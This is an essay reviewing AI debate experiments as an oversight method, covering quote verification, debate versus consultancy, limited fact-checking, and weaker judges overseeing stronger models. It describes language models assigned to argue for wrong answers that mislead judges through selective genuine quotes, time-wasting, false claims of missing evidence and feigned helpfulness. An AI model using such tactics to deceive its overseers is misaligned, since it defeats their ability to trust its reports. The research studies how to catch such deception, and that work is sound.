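A judge with poor reasoning also makes results hard to interpret. When Khan and colleagues varied the length of their debates, the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate. Had they used only the weaker judge, longer debates would have seemed to make judges less accurate. If debate failed even with a capable judge who lacked only a document, there would be little reason to expect it to work with a judge who was also worse at reasoning.

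These are good reasons to have run the experiments, but they don't make the results more representative. Even if debate must pass a test to work at all, that test can be much easier than the situations people care about.

The practical argument has also weakened over time. Khan and colleagues tried using a weaker model as judge, found no benefit from debate, and suggested returning to the idea with the next generation of models. By 2026, researchers could choose from many models of different strengths, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this range to create a gap between its debaters and its AI judges. The paper acknowledges that its measure of the gap, based on standard test scores, is also limited.

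### Genuine evidence for a false answer

The quote checker marks misleading and decisive quotations the same way. Defenders can therefore say that verification applies to both sides and that the honest debater still has to win the argument.

The consultancies show how persuasive a dishonest expert can be with genuine quotes by leaving out the passages that would refute the wrong answer. As Khan and colleagues point out, an honest consultant may also offer no contrary evidence because none exists, and the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart.

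In the human sessions run by Michael and colleagues, judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate, even though consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. The researchers suspect that consultants quote so much because the judge has no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even if no quote supports it.

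In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) use a mathematical model to study "feature debates", in which all the evidence is true. The world consists of a list of features, each with a value, like the pixels of an image. The debate is over some quantity *f* that depends on those values. Both debaters know every value. Each gives an answer, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features.

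The judge begins with correct probabilities for what the world might be like, updates them on the revealed features, and arrives at a final estimate of *f*. If the debaters' answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater scores

|estimate − *a*₂| − |estimate − *a*₁|

and the second scores the opposite. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey leave lies about features out of the model. They assume the judge can check one feature per debate and punish a false claim, so a lie that the opponent can point out would be a losing move. In effect, they suppose that the quote checker works perfectly and ask what can still go wrong.

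They prove that the true answer wins if it depends on at most *N* features, because the honest debater can reveal everything relevant without the other side's cooperation. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the judge can end up completely wrong.

Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work. All ten do, but the judge starts out thinking that each part is as likely to be broken as not. The honest debater reveals one working part per turn, while the opponent uses up turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the casing.

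| Turns for each debater | Probability the judge gives to the truth |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

After five turns each, the judge is 97% sure that the machine is broken, even though everything both debaters revealed was true. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs more evidence than the other to make its case. The sorting program example has the same imbalance.

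A dishonest debater can also waste the other side's time. Suppose a genuine inspection report records a crack in one part. To show that the crack no longer matters, the honest debater needs a repair record, a later test and an engineer's approval. The opponent can raise the problem in one turn, but answering it takes three. If the debate ends too soon, the judge has heard about the crack but not the full answer.

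Even a plain list of points for and against can mislead. Suppose ten independent studies each double the odds that a drug works, and two others each cut the odds to a quarter. A judge who starts at even odds and sees all twelve should end at 64 to 1 in favour, or about 98%. If each debater has time to present only two studies, the judge ends at 4 to 1 against, or 20%. Kovařík and Carey show that in debates of this kind, the size of the error depends on how much evidence each side has left unused. They suggest repeating a debate with the speaking order reversed, because a large change in the result can indicate an error. The order makes no difference in this example, so the test would miss the error.

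Kovařík and Carey also prove that short debates can work in the model. If a few features matter most and the importance of the rest falls off quickly, the judge can get close to the truth long before seeing everything. A short story with a few telling passages probably fits this condition better than a large scientific literature does.

### Where the defence stops

The model is harsher than a real debate in one important way: its judge takes each revealed feature at face value and never asks why a debater chose it. In the machine debate, a more thoughtful judge would notice that the opponent could have won by showing a single broken part but never did. After very few turns, that judge could conclude that all ten parts probably work.

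The model's debaters also cannot make general claims. In an ordinary debate, the honest side could say that every part works and challenge the opponent to name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to the success of debate. The game with the cat relies on them, because Bob's failure to reveal a pixel counts as an admission.

A judge can safely treat a debater's silence as an admission only if the debater would have found any contrary evidence and could have shown it to the judge. Both conditions hold for a machine whose every part the debaters can inspect, and roughly hold for a short story that both have read. They often fail in research. If nobody has run the trial that would show a drug is useless, an honest critic has no result to present, and a judge who treated that silence as an admission would approve the drug.

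The judge could instead refuse to accept any claim without positive proof. Michael and colleagues mention this as a fallback for debates that are too confusing to settle, and say it gives up some of the original proposal's power. In the machine example, the judge would again need to see all ten parts.

The defence therefore justifies giving debaters some evidence that the judge can check, which many debates about research, software and policy could also have. It does not justify assuming that the evidence will be complete enough for the judge to learn from what it leaves out, or that the two sides will agree on what it proves. Both assumptions hold when the evidence is a story hidden from the judge, and this helps the honest side even when nobody tries to invent a quote.

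## How much of the result depends on verified quotes?

In a hidden-story debate, the judge gets verified quotes, arguments about what they mean, and an expert on each side, together in one transcript. We can't tell from the judge's overall accuracy which of these contributed to the result. Several experiments kept the document hidden and changed one of the other parts.

### Debates with only quotes or only arguments

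Khan and colleagues ran their story questions in three versions, letting experts use only quotes from the story, only arguments in their own words, or both, as in the main experiments. They tested each version in debate and in consultancy, with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge.

In both formats, the judge was least accurate when the experts could not quote and most accurate when they only quoted. Khan and colleagues explain that experts defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotes, and that letting experts add their own words makes the dishonest ones more persuasive. They still let experts write their own arguments in the main experiments because people find those transcripts more natural to read and they are closer to how people use language models.

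Kenton and colleagues take this result as a sign that quote verification contributes more to accuracy on these stories than argument does. They add that people overseeing superhuman AI may not have a way to verify quotes. If they are right, the experiments are weak support for debate itself, because debate is supposed to help through argument, and a judge who reads only the verified quotes is just comparing the passages each side found.

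The arguments made the judge less accurate, which is surprising because discussing the quotes should help a judge who finds them inconclusive. In the earlier illustration, arguments that helped only in those cases raised accuracy from 75% to about 83%.

Arguments can lower accuracy only if they mislead the judge in some debates that the quotes alone would have settled. With the same invented numbers, they lower accuracy overall if the dishonest debater can explain away a decisive quote more than about 14% of the time. In the debate about Teena, a judge who saw only the two sides' quotes would not have heard the argument for ignoring the timing of the talk about isotopes.

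However, no version of the experiment let experts use unverified quotes. Removing quotes removed both the evidence and the checking, so the result shows that the judge needed text from the story, but not how much accuracy would fall if the quotes stayed and nobody verified them. Experts who could only quote may also have shown the judge more of the story than experts who spent part of their word limit arguing. The judge was always a language model, and people, who were more accurate than models in every format Khan and colleagues tried, might make better use of arguments.

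Marking quotes as verified also works only if the judge uses the marks. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes accepted quotes marked as unverified, despite an instruction to trust only verified ones.

### Persuasive debaters quote more

The checker may also explain why judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, one of the most encouraging findings from these experiments. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes and made up quotes less often. For every model they examined, choosing the best of several drafts or revising a draft after criticism increased the number of verified quotes.

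The model that picked the most persuasive draft could see which quotes the checker had verified. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore partly meant selecting for verified quotes, which help the judge even if the surrounding reasoning doesn't improve.

The same thing happened when researchers trained debaters instead of choosing among drafts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model to win debates about hidden stories. By the end of training, its speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start, and judges were four percentage points more accurate. A copy trained as a consultant, with no opponent, ended up quoting 70% fewer words than at the start, although that drop was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotes repeated ones from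 its first.

In a subject with no source text to check quotes against, a debater under pressure to persuade would have to improve in some other way. These experiments do not show that such improvement would help the judge as much.

### How judges decided and why they were wrong

Of the surveyed judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, 81% also said they relied mostly on quotes. But none reported usually deciding after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. If quotes alone had settled the debates, one round should often have been enough, so "relying on quotes" may have included listening to the debaters explain what the quotes meant.

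The errors are better evidence than the survey because they don't depend on judges knowing how they reach decisions. Khan and colleagues reviewed all 161 wrong verdicts out of the 953 in their main human trial by reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. An error could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

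| Cause that contributed to the error | Share of wrong verdicts in debate | Share of wrong verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with the right answer chose poor quotes | 67% | 13% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% | 5% |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 14% | 4% |
| Honest debater did not respond adequately to the opponent | 26% | does not apply |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
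| Judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | does not apply | 74% |

Most errors in debate therefore came from poor use of quotes. Often the honest debater didn't use a passage in the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim, or repeated an old quote instead of finding a new one. Khan and colleagues find this encouraging, since better debaters should choose better quotes. But choosing better quotes would help only when the source text contains a good passage to quote.

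In 26% of the errors, the answer was hard to show with quotes, which is a more direct reason for caution about other subjects. These errors occurred in only about 3% of all debates (26% of the 12% that ended in error), but the researchers had already filtered the questions for clear answers.

The analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it can't tell us how often judges are wrong when an answer is hard to quote. If such answers came up in 10% of all debates, judges were wrong in about 31% of those debates and 10% of the rest. If they came up in 26% of all debates, judges were wrong no more often in those debates than on average. The trial also used only 47 questions, each of which went to many judges, so a few awkward questions could have produced most of these errors.

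### Consultants had verified quotes too

In both human studies that found an advantage for debate, judges did about ten percentage points worse with consultants than with debaters. Consultants had the same quote checker as debaters, so verified quotes alone cannot explain the difference.

The pattern extends beyond short stories. Kenton and colleagues also tested two other kinds of hidden document, Wikipedia articles and experts' written explanations of the answers to very difficult science questions. Debaters and consultants could again show verified passages. Across the three tasks combined, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate also beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, a small model called Gemma 7B. Every judge was most accurate when it read the document itself.

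Nor did consultants do worse because they quoted less, as the figures from Michael and colleagues show.

| Expert and format | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Share of quoted text that was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 2% |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 35% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 26% |

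Judges in human consultancy saw roughly 1,600 characters of verified quotes per session, compared with about 980 in human debate. The extra evidence did not help. On the scoring rule that penalized each extra round, judges in human consultancy averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by stopping immediately and putting 50% on each answer.

Michael and colleagues found that judges reached the wrong answer in about 25 of the human consultancies, and that in 52% of those the judges had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The checker could verify any passage the consultant quoted, but it could not verify a claim that the story contained no evidence for the other side.

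Judges tried to get round this. In feedback sessions, participants recommended asking for long passages from the beginning and end of the story, asking the consultant to extend a particular quote, and describing a plausible case for the other answer to see how the consultant would attack it. Dishonest consultants developed tactics too, such as saying that the text held no evidence for the other answer or acting helpful when the judge became suspicious. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but Michael and colleagues expect it to become harder with larger bodies of evidence and more skilful experts.

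An opponent removes much of this burden, because someone who has read the same story and is arguing for the other answer has a strong incentive to quote the passage that the consultant left out. This is the best remaining explanation for debate's lead over consultancy. It depends on checkable text as much as the objection does, because an opponent who could not quote the missing passage could only assert that it existed.

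### When GPT-4 was the expert

With GPT-4 as the expert, Michael and colleagues found no lead for debate (78% against 80% for consultancy). With only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, debate could still have a true lead of ten points, so these figures are not good evidence that debate adds nothing. But there are also reasons to expect debate to help less with this model.

Human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they defended the wrong answer. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 when it lied clumsily or when they got it to give good arguments for the other side. When it was honest, judges found no such signs and could remain in doubt.

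If an expert can't hide the truth for long, the judge has less need of an opponent to reveal it. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent. On a five-point scale, judges rated its engagement with the other side's arguments at 1.6 on average, compared with 2.5 for human debaters, and about a third of the text it quoted had already appeared earlier in the same debate.

Khan and colleagues used a newer version of the model, chose the best of 16 drafts, and did find a large lead for debate. This fits the idea that the opponent's value grows as experts get better at hiding evidence and at finding it. However, when the judge was a model, part of that lead came from the judge's tendency to agree with consultants. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who always agreed would be right exactly half the time, however good the quotes were,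 because half the consultants were defending wrong answers. The judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy therefore reflects its willingness to agree as well as the evidence that consultants withheld.

### Does the opponent need to reply?

An opponent could help the judge by giving evidence for the other answer or by exposing flaws in the first expert's case. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the experts' cases on 433 questions about stories hidden from the judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human judges' verdicts from the two earlier studies to reduce its tendency to agree with consultants.

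| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One expert's case, for an answer that is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together, by experts who never see each other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, by experts who can reply to each other | 77% |

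Debate led a single consultant by nine points, and double consultancy, which allowed no replies, accounted for seven of them. The other two may not come from replies either, since judges were just as accurate when debates lasted a single turn, which left no chance to respond. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts. They think the remaining difference may come from training, since a model that practises against an opponent has less to gain from tricks such as repetition and unsupported claims.

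These results change the explanation slightly. The opponent only has to present the best evidence for its own answer, which will often include passages the other side would prefer to leave out. It doesn't have to notice that they are missing from the other side's case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a similar result for code and logic problems without a hidden document, where one independent critique gave most of debate's benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

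In earlier results from Khan and colleagues, the model judge was no more accurate after several rounds than after one or two. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that these questions may give no advantage to debaters who point out flaws in each other's answers. Their own debates about hidden documents also gained nothing from running for three rounds instead of one. These results make it harder to generalise from the stories, because the original case for debate was that a lie is easier to refute than to tell.

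Some evidence points the other way. Arnesen and colleagues also split their questions by whether the debating model would have chosen to defend the right answer. Where it would have, debate and double consultancy were almost level, at 82.5% and 82.2%. On the other, harder questions, debate led by 65.7% to 62.0%. Their debaters were small models and may have been bad at refutation.

Replies may matter more when people take part. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 21% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had not responded to the opponent. These percentages have the same weakness as Khan and colleagues' figures, because nobody counted how often debates with the same faults ended in the right verdict.

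Adding an opponent can also make judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it believes. On the hidden documents, that answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate when they heard only the expert than in debates where one side defended the expert's choice. The opponent sometimes talked the judge out of a correct answer. When the expert had chosen wrongly, though, judges did much better with an opponent.

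### A judge with only a few checks

The quote checker tests every tagged passage and almost never makes a mistake, since it only compares strings of words. Most ways of checking a claim are slower and less reliable, so an overseer could check only some of what the debaters say. In an experiment posted online in 2026, an independent researcher found that checking a few claims could be worse than checking none.

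The researcher used a language model to write page-long descriptions of three invented continents, covering their governments, histories and unresolved problems. The model also wrote 106 questions about the continents, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Answering a question required several facts from the description. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, read the description and debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all. Each debate lasted three rounds.

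The judge could not read the description, and the debaters had no tool to certify quotes. Instead, after reading the debate, the judge could ask another copy of the same model whether the description supported a claim. This checker had the full text and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The researcher varied how many questions the judge could ask and used two judges, one as capable as the debaters and the other a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters.

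| Checks allowed | Larger judge fooled | Smaller judge fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

With one or two checks, the larger judge chose the wrong answer more than four times as often as with none. The smaller judge also got worse, though its increase with one check is small enough to be due to chance. The 0% error rate with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. If the true rate were still 1.9%, as with no checks, 39 debates would pass without an error nearly half the time, so this result doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

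The researcher then read debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them, and found two kinds of failure. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began when the checker wrongly answered "no" to a question about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", which made the honest debater's whole case look less trustworthy.

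In the other kind of failure, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the checker correctly confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors were like this. In a debate about the blockade, for example, a judge might confirm that the rival country kept control of the mountain passes and treat this as proof that it came out ahead, even though the country lost 60% of its toll revenue.

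The faulty checker is partly a problem with this particular experiment. A program that matches quotes would not have mistaken a claim the text doesn't mention for one it contradicts, but it also could not have answered the judge's question, which was about what the text meant. An overseer who wants claims checked for meaning has to rely on something that can misread. The judge's habit of trusting a debater because of one confirmed fact is harder to blame on the design, and a perfect quote checker would not fix it.

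The 1.9% in the first row seems to contradict the objection, but the dishonest debaters may have been too weak to test it. The larger judge found the truth in 98% of debates with no certified quotes and no checks, although Khan and colleagues had warned that a liar in this position could make up a story. In the sample debate about the blockade, however, the dishonest side accepted that iron production had overtaken the old bronze production and that the rival had lost toll revenue, and argued only that these facts mattered less than they seemed to. It did not invent a collapse in trade or a ruinous war, which the judge could not have disproved.

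The questions may have encouraged this restraint, because each wrong answer came with a suggested line of argument. The right answer about the blockade also contained more precise facts than the wrong one, which might have been a clue. No judge in the experiment saw the answers without a debate. The researcher suggests that the debating model may have been too small to produce convincing but subtly wrong arguments. A stricter test would instruct the dishonest debater to invent whatever facts it needed and measure how often a judge with no checks still chose the right answer.

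## What happens when the gap is in ability instead of access?

Most of the experiments described so far hid a text from the judge. If debate works because opposing experts expose each other's mistakes, it should also help a judge who sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well. But if it works mainly by giving the judge facts from the hidden text, most of the benefit should disappear when the judge can read that text too.

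In most experiments where the judge could see the whole problem, debate helped little compared with letting the judge answer alone. But in 2026, researchers found an arrangement in which a second model clearly helped some weaker judges, even though nothing was hidden from them.

### Judges who could skim the passage

Experimenters limited the judge's reading time before anyone hid the stories completely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from QuALITY. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with up to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge of a wrong answer as of a right one.

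The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They saw the passage alone, the passage with both sides' extracts, or the passage with extracts and arguments. Clicking an extract took them to its place in the passage, so they could check the context.

When the workers saw only the passage, their accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Extracts raised it to 72.3% to 74.0%. When the workers also saw the arguments, it was 67.7% to 71.7%. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

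The problem might have been that the writers could not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added written counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose 16 of the better judges from a pilot and allowed them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges saw the extracts and could decline to answer. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

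These judges lacked time, not reasoning ability, so the experiments reduced the information gap without creating an ability gap. They still help separate the effect of evidence from the effect of argument. As in the quotes-only debates run by Khan and colleagues, passages from the story helped the judge, but the experts' commentary on them did not. This supports the view that most of the benefit of the hidden-story debates came from the text.

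### The trials that came before the hidden stories

Khan and colleagues turned to stories hidden from the judge after debate had failed in other settings. They first used GPT-4 for both debaters and the judge, and all three saw the same question. On nine of ten standard test sets, the judge was less accurate after a debate than GPT-4 was alone with the best of several prompting methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common false beliefs.

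GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all ten, so the researchers tried GPQA, a set of very difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions written by experts in those fields. GPT-4 got fewer than 40% of them right, and the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive argument.

Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, explained in an online discussion that a debate transcript mostly adds noise when the judge already does well alone. He added that when the judge does badly, the debaters do too, because the judge and debaters are the same model.

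A judge weaker than the debaters should avoid this problem. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of GPT-4 on tasks including MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments for the debates to help.

Valentine doesn't think these failures are "very strong evidence", because the team tried for only a few weeks and did not train any of the models to debate. Valentine thinks a more serious test would use debaters from the next generation of models and GPT-4 as the judge, on tasks where the newer model alone does much better than GPT-4 alone. If debate did not improve GPT-4's answers there, Valentine would become less confident in debate.

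Khan and colleagues chose the hidden-story design partly because debate worked there after it had failed elsewhere. Their well-known positive result on stories is still real, but it may not represent how well debate works in other settings.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden document

The broadest comparison is the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, who ran debates on nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions. In three of the tasks, the debaters had a document that the judge could not see. In five others, the judge and debaters had the same information. These were MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, school arithmetic problems and artificial logic puzzles. The ninth used university-level questions with pictures, which the judge could also see.

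In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, so the researchers could vary the ability gap while keeping the debaters the same.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, document hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, five text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
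| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no ability gap to overcome. For the middle judges, debate gave "either small or no benefit". One positive result among four judges, with a *p*-value not far below 0.05, is weak evidence of a real gain. On the picture questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

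Debate beat assigned consultancy in all three groups of tasks, so its lead over consultancy does not depend on a hidden document. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the lead was statistically significant on the picture questions. But the researchers point out that assigned consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

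#### The same questions with and without an explanation

The study uses two versions of GPQA, and comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test of the hidden document. In one version, nobody has any extra material. In the other, the debaters receive an expert's written explanation of the correct answer and can show the judge verified passages from it.

Kenton and colleagues tested for statistical significance on groups of tasks rather than on each task. Debate beat direct answering for three of the four judges in the group that includes GPQA with the explanation, but gave little or no benefit in the group that includes GPQA without it. The GPQA results alone would not settle much, since an accuracy of about 60% on 128 questions has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way.

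The explanation also changes what the debaters know and what they can quote. Debaters may not know the answer without it, as Khan and colleagues found with GPT-4, but the explanation gives them both the answer and the reasons. The dishonest debater then has to find supporting quotes in a text written to show that the other answer is right, whereas a long story usually contains some passages that favour the wrong answer. Any extra benefit in this version could therefore come from hiding the document, from debaters who know more, or from an unusually one-sided source.

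Every judge still did best when it read the document, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that information is best used directly instead of being passed through a debate. They say strong evidence for debate would be judges scoring clearly higher with it than when answering directly, and ideally as high as when reading the document, but they found neither overall.

#### Where judges went wrong

The researchers also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer even though nothing was hidden from it. In 11 of the 12 debates about the logic puzzles, the judge made a mistake in logic, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

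The other 12 errors were on TruthfulQA questions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that helped its case. Only one of the 24 errors happened because the judge needed outside evidence that nobody could verify for it.

In the hidden-story debates, most errors involved an honest debater who quoted the wrong passages. When nothing was hidden, the honest debater often argued adequately, but the judge could not follow the argument. A quote checker would not have helped a judge who read a correct objection and still reasoned badly.

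Some of this weakness may come from how companies train models. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judge models had far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and that training them as judges might help. Telling the judges to reason in writing before deciding did not help, and often made them less accurate.

### A critic that can agree

Two years later, a small research group had more success with judges who could see everything, although its early results were poor. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Showing the judge only the proposed answers worked at least as well as either format.

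They then changed the tasks and the format. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, written with Naman Goyal and published that May, uses 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver must work out an abstract rule and produce the exact grid that follows from it. Both tasks have reliable answer keys, because a program can run hidden tests on the code or compare the grids.

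A model called the proposer writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and responds by agreeing or disagreeing, and the two may then exchange further speeches. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the solution and everything the two models write, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer explains its own solution with no critic.

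Debaters and consultants don't have to defend answers they rate as wrong. This makes open consultancy a fairer comparison than assigned consultancy, but it also makes the debate less adversarial than in the original proposal.

#### How the researchers score a judge

A judge who approves everything can look good on accuracy if most solutions are correct. The researchers therefore use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. For each of the two verdicts, precision (*P*) is the share of solutions given that verdict that deserved it, and recall (*R*) is the share of solutions deserving it that received it. Then

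F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

macro-F1 = (F1 for "correct" + F1 for "incorrect") / 2

If 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is about 0.76 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect" because it never rejects anything, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

#### Which pairs of models benefited

The researchers tested five pairs of models. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how much debate raised macro-F1 over open consultancy, and how often the judge checked the solution for itself.

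| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 14 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles: Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 14 | 99% | 98% |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 1 | 82% | 31% |
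| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 0 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to 7 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, and they treat 7 as the safer estimate. Using that estimate, debate added 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs. For the other two, a gain of more than about three to five points is unlikely, though the results don't show that debate had no effect.

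Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more bad solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a bad solution the more important error when a judge's verdicts train another model, because it rewards the reasoning behind that solution.

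#### Two conditions for a useful critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check instead of just summarising it.

The critic should be compared with a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly better than that judge in all three successful pairs, slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair, and less than one point better in the smaller Qwen pair. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this alone did not predict where debate would help.

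Checking followed the same pattern. The gpt-oss judge worked through the solution itself in 82% of the consultancies the researchers reviewed, but in only 31% of the debates. Once another model had given an opinion, the judge usually reported the disagreement without trying to settle it.

The experiment had only five pairs, and in each pair the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it can't show whether both are necessary. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

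The successful judges may also have been checking less than their checking rates suggest, because those rates come only from correct verdicts. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that added mathematics problems, reports that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, the researchers think much of the benefit comes from a better-informed critic whose verdict the judge is "likely just rubber stamping".

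This matters because a judge who copies a good critic will also copy a dishonest one. Discussing the results, a reader who had worked on the earlier adversarial debates said the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research should test the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial and said they planned to test both kinds under training. Their experiment shows that an honest second opinion can help a judge with full access to the problem, but it provides much less evidence about whether that judge could resist a capable liar.

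### How much room the judge had to improve

Besides the missing document, these experiments differ in how much the judge could improve. In the hidden-story debates, the model judge had 44.5 points to gain, and debate recovered about 62% of them. If a judge already scores 85% alone and could reach 92.5% at most, recovering the same 62% would be a gain of less than five points. An experiment with 128 questions could easily miss a gain that small.

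One result supports this explanation directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* kept the transcripts of the larger Qwen pair's coding debates and replaced only the judge, using a model as large as the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3. Since nothing was hidden from either judge, using a weaker one was enough to make debate look much more useful.

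Kenton and colleagues found something similar in their later training experiments, where a deliberately weakened judge benefited more from extra rounds of debate.

Room for improvement cannot explain every result, though. Gemma 7B had more to gain than any other judge in the 2024 study and still did worse with debate on tasks where nothing was hidden. A high starting score also can't explain why some judges became less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two AI judges had the same room to improve, since each chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.068).

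### Can a judge ignore the debate?

Khan and colleagues worry that a judge who can see the whole problem will ignore the debaters, and there is some evidence for this. In a separate part of the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues varied the strength of the debaters. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate on tasks with a hidden document, but their strength made less difference when judges could see everything. There were also many cases in the logic puzzles where a judge read a correct objection and failed to use it.

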